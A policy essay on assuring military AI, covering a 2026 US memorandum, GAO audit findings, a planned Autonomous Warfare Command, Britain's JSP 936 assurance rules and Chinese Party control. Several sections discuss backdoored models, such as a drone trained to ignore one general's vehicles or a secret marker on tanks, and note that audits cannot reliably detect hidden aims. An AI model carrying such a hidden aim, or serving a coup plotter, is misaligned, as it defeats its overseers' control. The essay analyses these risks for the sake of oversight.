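The White House's June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), makes assurance one of four priorities, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. National security agencies must ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". They must also use "contractual clauses or other means" to ensure that no company or adversary can disable a system or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

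Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum did not identify an office responsible for assurance or direct any money to it. They are right about the money, because the memorandum provides for research and an AI test range only "subject to the availability of appropriations", meaning if Congress funds them.

The claim about the office is only partly right. The memorandum gives the director of national intelligence, the secretary of defense and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to write a joint strategy for assurance. They must also submit standard methods for testing AI. The NSA has more experience of hidden flaws than most agencies, because it spent decades exploiting weaknesses in Crypto AG's cipher machines. But the memorandum does not name an office to apply the testing methods to every new model.

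Both documents were due by 3 October. The test methods may remain partly secret, since the memorandum requires publication only "where appropriate".

### The auditors' count

On 14 October 2026, Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, published a report on the Pentagon's work on responsible AI (GAO-27-107837). *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), which summarises the findings, reports that the division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. Of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 were still incomplete in April.

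A council meant to coordinate this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other tasks, including guidance on generative AI. The auditors recommended that the Pentagon address the staff shortage and give the council a formal charter.

The shortage affects weapons because Directive 3000.09 requires any AI in a weapon to be consistent with the 2022 plan. The officials who approve an autonomous weapon therefore have to check it against a plan that was only 55 per cent complete in April. The figures do not show that any particular weapon went untested, since the 64 efforts probably differ in importance and the services and DOT&E employ their own testers.

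### A command for autonomous weapons

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service would also set up its own command under it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

In early December the Autonomous Warfare Command was still mostly a plan. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a 30 November memo that sets out the next steps. The Pentagon is to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December, send the president its choice of commander by 7 January, and have the command ready for its first operations by 1 October 2027.

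Congress must authorise a new combatant command. If it does not pass the legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. The Senate's draft defence act would permit a similar command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to a Senate Armed Services Committee summary.

The services have bought drones separately, and drones that cannot communicate with one another are of little use in a joint attack. A single command could fix this by setting common standards, and it could also collect reports of failures from all the services. The memo's mission statement focuses on building many cheap machines quickly and does not mention testing.

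According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, one bill would make the new command's head the main authority for operational tests of autonomous systems. If so, the officer responsible for getting these weapons into service would also judge whether they work. The Navy bureau that developed the Mark 14 torpedo had a similar conflict of interest when crews reported its failures.

As a central headquarters, the command could also undo the protection that comes from dividing control of the robots among many officers. That risk depends on whether the command only trains and equips the robot forces or can also give them orders in an emergency, which the memo does not specify.

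### The value of a month of testing

Delay can also do harm. At Dhahran in 1991, soldiers died while a software correction was on its way to their battery. In the memorandum, Trump blamed earlier bureaucracy for slowing adoption and leaving agencies dependent on single suppliers, while other countries continued to develop their own military AI. Schmidt and Guertin agree that the old purchasing process, which often took years, is too slow.

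Schmidt and Guertin argue that less testing can also slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to use a system whose limits they don't know. A published test report shows them where the system works and where it fails.

A simple calculation shows when it is worth waiting for tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army gives its current AI model 1,000 tasks a month and the model makes 40 errors. A new model has a 90 per cent chance of making 20 errors a month and a 10 per cent chance of having a weakness that would cause 200 errors a month and that nobody would notice in use.

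| Choice | Expected errors in a year |
|---|---|
| Adopt the new model at once | 456 |
| Spend one month on tests that reveal the weakness | 282 |
| Spend six months on tests that reveal the weakness | 372 |
| Spend one month on tests that cannot reveal it | 458 |

Good tests are worth the delay here, even if they take six months, and are better if they take less time. But a month of tests that cannot find the weakness is slightly worse than no tests. The figures also overstate the value of testing, because soldiers would probably notice a model that made five times as many errors as the old one.

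The Pentagon's critics have the better argument on ordinary mistakes, which a well-staffed test office can find in weeks. The cuts at DOT&E and the empty posts in the responsible-AI division make this testing slower or less thorough. But auditors cannot yet reliably find hidden aims, so waiting longer would help little there unless the Pentagon used the time to develop better methods.

### Who checks loyalty?

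None of these documents explicitly assigns an office to check whom an AI system serves, but the directive and the memorandum both impose closely related duties that give testers grounds to look for a backdoor. The directive requires protection against "unauthorized parties" and lists enemy infiltration of the supply chain among the possible causes of failure. The memorandum requires safeguards against suppliers and adversaries who might disable or change a system.

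DOT&E could go further under the current text. It must already judge whether weapons work against an enemy who takes realistic countermeasures, and a secret marker painted on tanks could count as one. Testers could, for example, repaint target vehicles at random. The assurance strategy, the new steering committee or a classified annex to the memorandum may also assign someone to search for hidden aims.

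These duties mainly guard against outsiders and offer little protection against someone in charge. The directive's reviewers check that a weapon acts consistently with its commander's intentions. A robot force that obeyed one person unconditionally would meet that standard very well. The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives", so a model that adopted a coup plotter's objectives as readily as a lawful commander's would count as highly steerable.

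The memorandum defines the chain of command as a means "to accomplish a lawful objective". That phrase could support a requirement that machines refuse to help with a coup, but no one is responsible for testing whether they would. The directive also requires a legal review under domestic law. Lawyers could object to a weapon that took orders from a private company's chief executive, but would find it harder to object to one that obeyed every order from the president, who is the commander-in-chief.

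The president can also dismiss the secretary, the officials who approve autonomous weapons and the director of operational testing, but not members of Congress. The Pentagon needs Congress's authorisation for the new command, and legislators could make it conditional on an outside inspection of the rules that determine whose orders the machines follow.

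## Britain's assurance rules and China's demand for Party control

No published US rule explicitly makes an office responsible for checking whom an AI system serves. Britain and China each address a different part of the problem. Britain's defence ministry has detailed rules for showing that an AI system works and for naming the people accountable for it. Chinese law specifies whom the armed forces must serve, but China has not published a way to test whether an AI system does so.

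### Named officers and risk ratings

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, sets out the British rules. They cover both target-recognition software and language models in personnel offices, a much wider range than the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers. The cover note describes the rules as an "aiming point or ideal end state". Teams that cannot yet comply must understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

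Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), 17 had done so by October 2025, including the Army and the Oil and Pipeline Agency. Every year the organisation's board must send a statement that its use of AI is ethical, backed by auditable evidence, to the ministry's second permanent secretary, a senior civil servant. When developers hand a system to an operational unit, the senior officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk. These officers make sure that other people have built, tested and certified the systems, but do none of that work themselves.

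The level of approval depends on a risk rating, which combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, ministers |
| Major | A committee for the whole of defence, such as the one that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation that runs the project, which may delegate the decision |

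Teams rate the risk that remains, assuming all the safeguards work as intended. Suppose a drone's software labels 2 per cent of civilian lorries as military, and analysts are expected to catch nine in ten of these mistakes. That would leave an error rate of 0.2 per cent. If the analysts catch only half, the rate is 1 per cent, five times as high. A team that overrates its analysts may therefore send the project to a less senior approver than it needs.

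The rules require evidence throughout a system's life. Developers define the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, and a separate team verifies the model on data not used in training. That team must test the system at the edges of those conditions and show that it behaves safely beyond them. Once it is in service, its users must monitor its performance and check that conditions have not changed. After retraining, testers must check the old abilities as well as the new ones.

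The ministry accepts that this evidence has a gap. In ordinary software, engineers can trace each requirement to the code that meets it, but they often can't do this in a trained model. Developers must then show that the training method and the data together meet the requirement's intent. The remaining uncertainty will be too great for some uses, and the rules forbid AI in those cases.

### An assurance case for a surveillance drone

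An assurance case starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims. Its author then explains why the evidence supports each smaller claim. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes the same approach for the Pentagon, with evidence ranging from records of the training data to the results of security tests.

Imagine that the British Army wants a drone that photographs roads and reports military vehicles to an analyst. The main claim is that, in clear daylight over northern Europe, analysts can rely on its reports and it does not endanger people below. A simple case might look like this, with invented test results:

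| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone stays in its assigned area | Ordinary code turns it back at the boundary, whatever the model does | A proof of the code, and flights with satellite navigation jammed | Strong |
| The model finds at least 95% of military vehicles | It did so on pictures like those it will take in service | It found 970 of 1,000 vehicles in pictures its developers had never seen | Good for similar pictures |
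| Analysts notice its mistakes | They compare each report with the picture | A trial in which testers planted false reports | Moderate |
| Updates do not make it worse | Each version stays fixed in use and has passed the old and new tests | Test results, and a hash of the weights in each drone | Good for whatever the tests cover |
| Nobody has trained it to ignore certain vehicles | The developer controlled access to the data and auditors looked for hidden aims | Access logs, data records and an audit report | Weakest |

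If the model finds 970 of 1,000 vehicles in a test, there is 95 per cent confidence that it will find about 96 per cent or more in similar pictures. But if all the pictures came from ten flights in one week of June, they share the same light and foliage, and the evidence is closer to ten trials than to 1,000. Someone also has to notice in January that the claim doesn't cover a drone flying over snow.

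This case also needs a claim that limits false alarms, but it has none. Suppose the drone passes 100 military vehicles and 10,000 civilian ones, and mislabels 1 per cent of the civilian ones as military. It would send the analyst 97 correct reports and 100 false ones. A reviewer who checked only the five claims in the table would miss this problem.

The fourth claim is easier to support if the model cannot learn in flight. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2025) recommends that early uses of machine learning in aircraft rely on models that stay fixed after training.

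The evidence for the last claim is weak because auditors cannot yet reliably find a hidden aim. The logs record who had access to the data, which helps only if those people were honest and the logs are complete. The main claim depends on all five smaller ones, so a reviewer can be no more sure of it than of the least certain of them. A reviewer who is 99 per cent sure of the first four and 70 per cent sure of the fifth can be at most 70 per cent sure of the main claim.

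Two reviewers might also disagree about that 70 per cent. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which covers discussions of such cases for industrial machinery, reports that objective criteria for accepting one are hard to set. It adds that a supplier could hide the inner part of a case to protect its trade secrets. For the drone, that part might include the training data, where a reviewer would look for tampering.

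### The rules in practice

In its 2025 report, the Ministry of Defence described its progress as "at a formative stage". More than half of its organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. All the senior officers stressed the need for skilled people in their statements, and the ministry called the shortage of them its most significant challenge. The report does not say how many systems the rules have stopped or sent back for more work, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rules have changed any decision.

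Outside scrutiny has been irregular. The Ministry of Defence has had an ethics panel of experts from universities, industry and civil society since 2021. *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) shows that the panel met in December 2025 for the first time since February. Outsiders cannot check how teams decide their risk ratings, because the toolkit they use is not public.

Most critics accept the rules but want better ways to apply them. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed JSP 936 in June 2026 and identified eight areas of difficulty, including judging whether evidence is adequate. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026) found in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* that the supply of assurance services and the demand for them are both limited.

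The work is also growing. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) reports that 26 suppliers have contracts to provide AI decision support for a single Army programme, ASGARD. Its proposals are meant to help the ministry buy AI faster and sustain it afterwards. In its handbook for suppliers, the ministry's Defence AI Centre treats assurance as a repeated process and asks for documents about the whole system as well as the model, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

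A buyer who cannot work out how a model fails has to rely on its vendor, as the trade association techUK points out in *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*. Britain reduced this kind of dependence on Huawei through the centre in Banbury, where security-cleared Huawei employees read the code under a board chaired by a British official. Under JSP 936, teams may have to do extra checks when a supplier's evidence falls short, but the ministry has too few people who could do them.

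### Legal review of weapons that change

New weapons also need a legal review. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges member states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. In Britain, military lawyers review whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can aim it at military targets alone. China is also a party to the protocol but has published little about its reviews. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

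The lawyers' conclusion about an artillery shell remains valid because the shell does not change. Their conclusion about a weapon that uses a trained model depends partly on how often the model mistakes civilians for soldiers, and retraining can change that. If a review takes three months and developers retrain the model every month, three newer versions will exist by the time the lawyers finish. The unit must then choose between the outdated version the lawyers approved and the current, unreviewed one.

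Lawyers could instead approve a range of versions. The approval would cover any version that passed a fixed set of tests and attacked only listed types of target, and any other version would need a new review. This works for changes that the tests can measure, but it would not work for a weapon that kept learning in the field, because copies used in different places would each become a different weapon that the lawyers had not reviewed.

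An Article 36 review also does little to test loyalty. A robot that attacked only soldiers and hit them accurately could pass even if it took orders from someone planning a coup.

International talks have not yet produced rules specifically for autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026 the 128 members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules, that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, and that the agreement leaves open whether any rules will be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, quoted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*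 (2026), called the agreement a mandate to begin drafting, while campaigners called it watered down.

### What Chinese officers write about AI

Laws, white papers and statements to the United Nations set out China's official position. Officers and engineers also publish under their own names in military journals and in the *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Editors vet these articles, but that does not make them doctrine.

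China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". In a 2021 position paper for the UN talks, China called for weapons to remain under human control and for people to be able to suspend them at any time. In a second paper, in 2022, China defined unacceptable autonomous weapons as those that are lethal, work without any human intervention, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and keep learning in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon had to meet all five conditions, so one with a working off-switch would not qualify. Few armies would want a weapon that met them all. China wrote the 2021 and 2022 papers for foreign diplomats, so they are weak evidence of what the PLA requires of its own machines.

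Individual views range from enthusiastic to worried. Zeng Yi, an executive at the state arms maker Norinco, predicted in 2018 that lethal autonomous weapons would be common by 2025, as Gregory Allen reported in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019). In 2025 three authors in the *PLA Daily* warned that faulty humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately, according to the South China Morning Post. They wanted humanoid robots to obey, respect and protect humans, but this requirement does not specify which humans a robot should obey when people disagree.

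Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) read dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). In them, Chinese defence experts doubted that AI systems were trustworthy enough and saw problems with military data, communications networks, testing and technical standards.

Part of the problem with data is that China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its developers have to rely heavily on exercises, simulations and other countries' wars. If the opposing side in an exercise follows a script, a model trained on the results learns to beat the script. Western armies have the same difficulty with simulated enemies, but the United States at least has records from recent campaigns.

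These articles are good evidence of what worries Chinese specialists, but not of how well Chinese weapons work, because an author may stress a problem to win research money to solve it. The worries have not stopped the PLA from buying AI. An earlier CSET study, *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), examined 343 contracts for AI equipment from 2020 alone.

### Party command and machines

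China's National Defence Law places the armed forces under the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. The principle dates from the 1920s, and Mao Zedong expressed it as "the Party commands the gun". Soldiers swear to obey the Party's leadership. Commanders share responsibility for their units with political commissars, and Party committees make the main decisions.

All of this is official, but how it applies to autonomous weapons is less clear. The principle of Party control could make such weapons attractive to the Party's leaders, because a machine would not refuse an order unless someone had built it to. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army into Beijing against protesters. The army went in without him, and a military court later sent him to prison for five years. Xi Jinping has also complained that some officers cannot judge a situation or make operational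 decisions, and Elsa Kania suggested in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that these weaknesses could encourage the PLA to rely on AI.

The same principle also gives the leaders reason to be cautious. A commissar can question an officer, read his reports and ask his colleagues about him, but cannot learn much by questioning a model that someone has trained to hide its aim. Whoever controls an autonomous force could turn it against the Party, and the leaders do not fully trust their generals. In October 2025 the Party announced that it had expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces. The official charges were corruption and breaches of discipline.

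### What each system could detect

Suppose the surveillance drone from the assurance case begins to miss vehicles in snow. Under the British rules, a named officer should have made sure that someone is monitoring its results. With enough skilled staff, the unit would probably find the fault. China's principle of Party command does not help to detect such a fault. Chinese authors want better testing too, but outsiders cannot see what procedures the PLA follows.

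An engineer could train the drone to ignore one general's vehicles. JSP 936 requires teams to record where their data came from and to analyse the risk of poisoning, which might expose such an engineer. A Chinese commissar could look for a motive by investigating the engineer's friends, money and political contacts. Investigating people can work even when nobody can read the model's weights, and Britain does something similar when it vets staff for security clearances. Neither the data checks nor the investigations examine what the model has learned.

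The British and Chinese approaches differ most when the danger comes from a country's own leaders. The British rules require that people remain accountable for a system and in control of it, but they do not specify which people a machine should obey if ministers and Parliament are in conflict. The closest provision is a list of effects on people that teams should consider, including whether a system upholds democratic values and freedom from repression. A team could use that item to object to robots that would fire on protesters, but the rules include no instruction to test for this.

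Under the Chinese principle, a machine should obey the Party, but to build that into a weapon, engineers would have to decide whose signature counts as the Party's. The constitution gives the chairman of the military commission overall responsibility for its work, so the simplest design would obey him alone. Robots built this way would have a singular loyalty and could still pass every test of obedience.

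It would also fail to settle a dispute within the leadership. In October 1976, a month after Mao's death, Hua Guofeng and his allies used the leadership's guard unit to arrest Mao's widow, Jiang Qing, and three other members of the Politburo. Because there were Party leaders on both sides, a requirement to serve the Party would not have determined which side a robot guard should obey.
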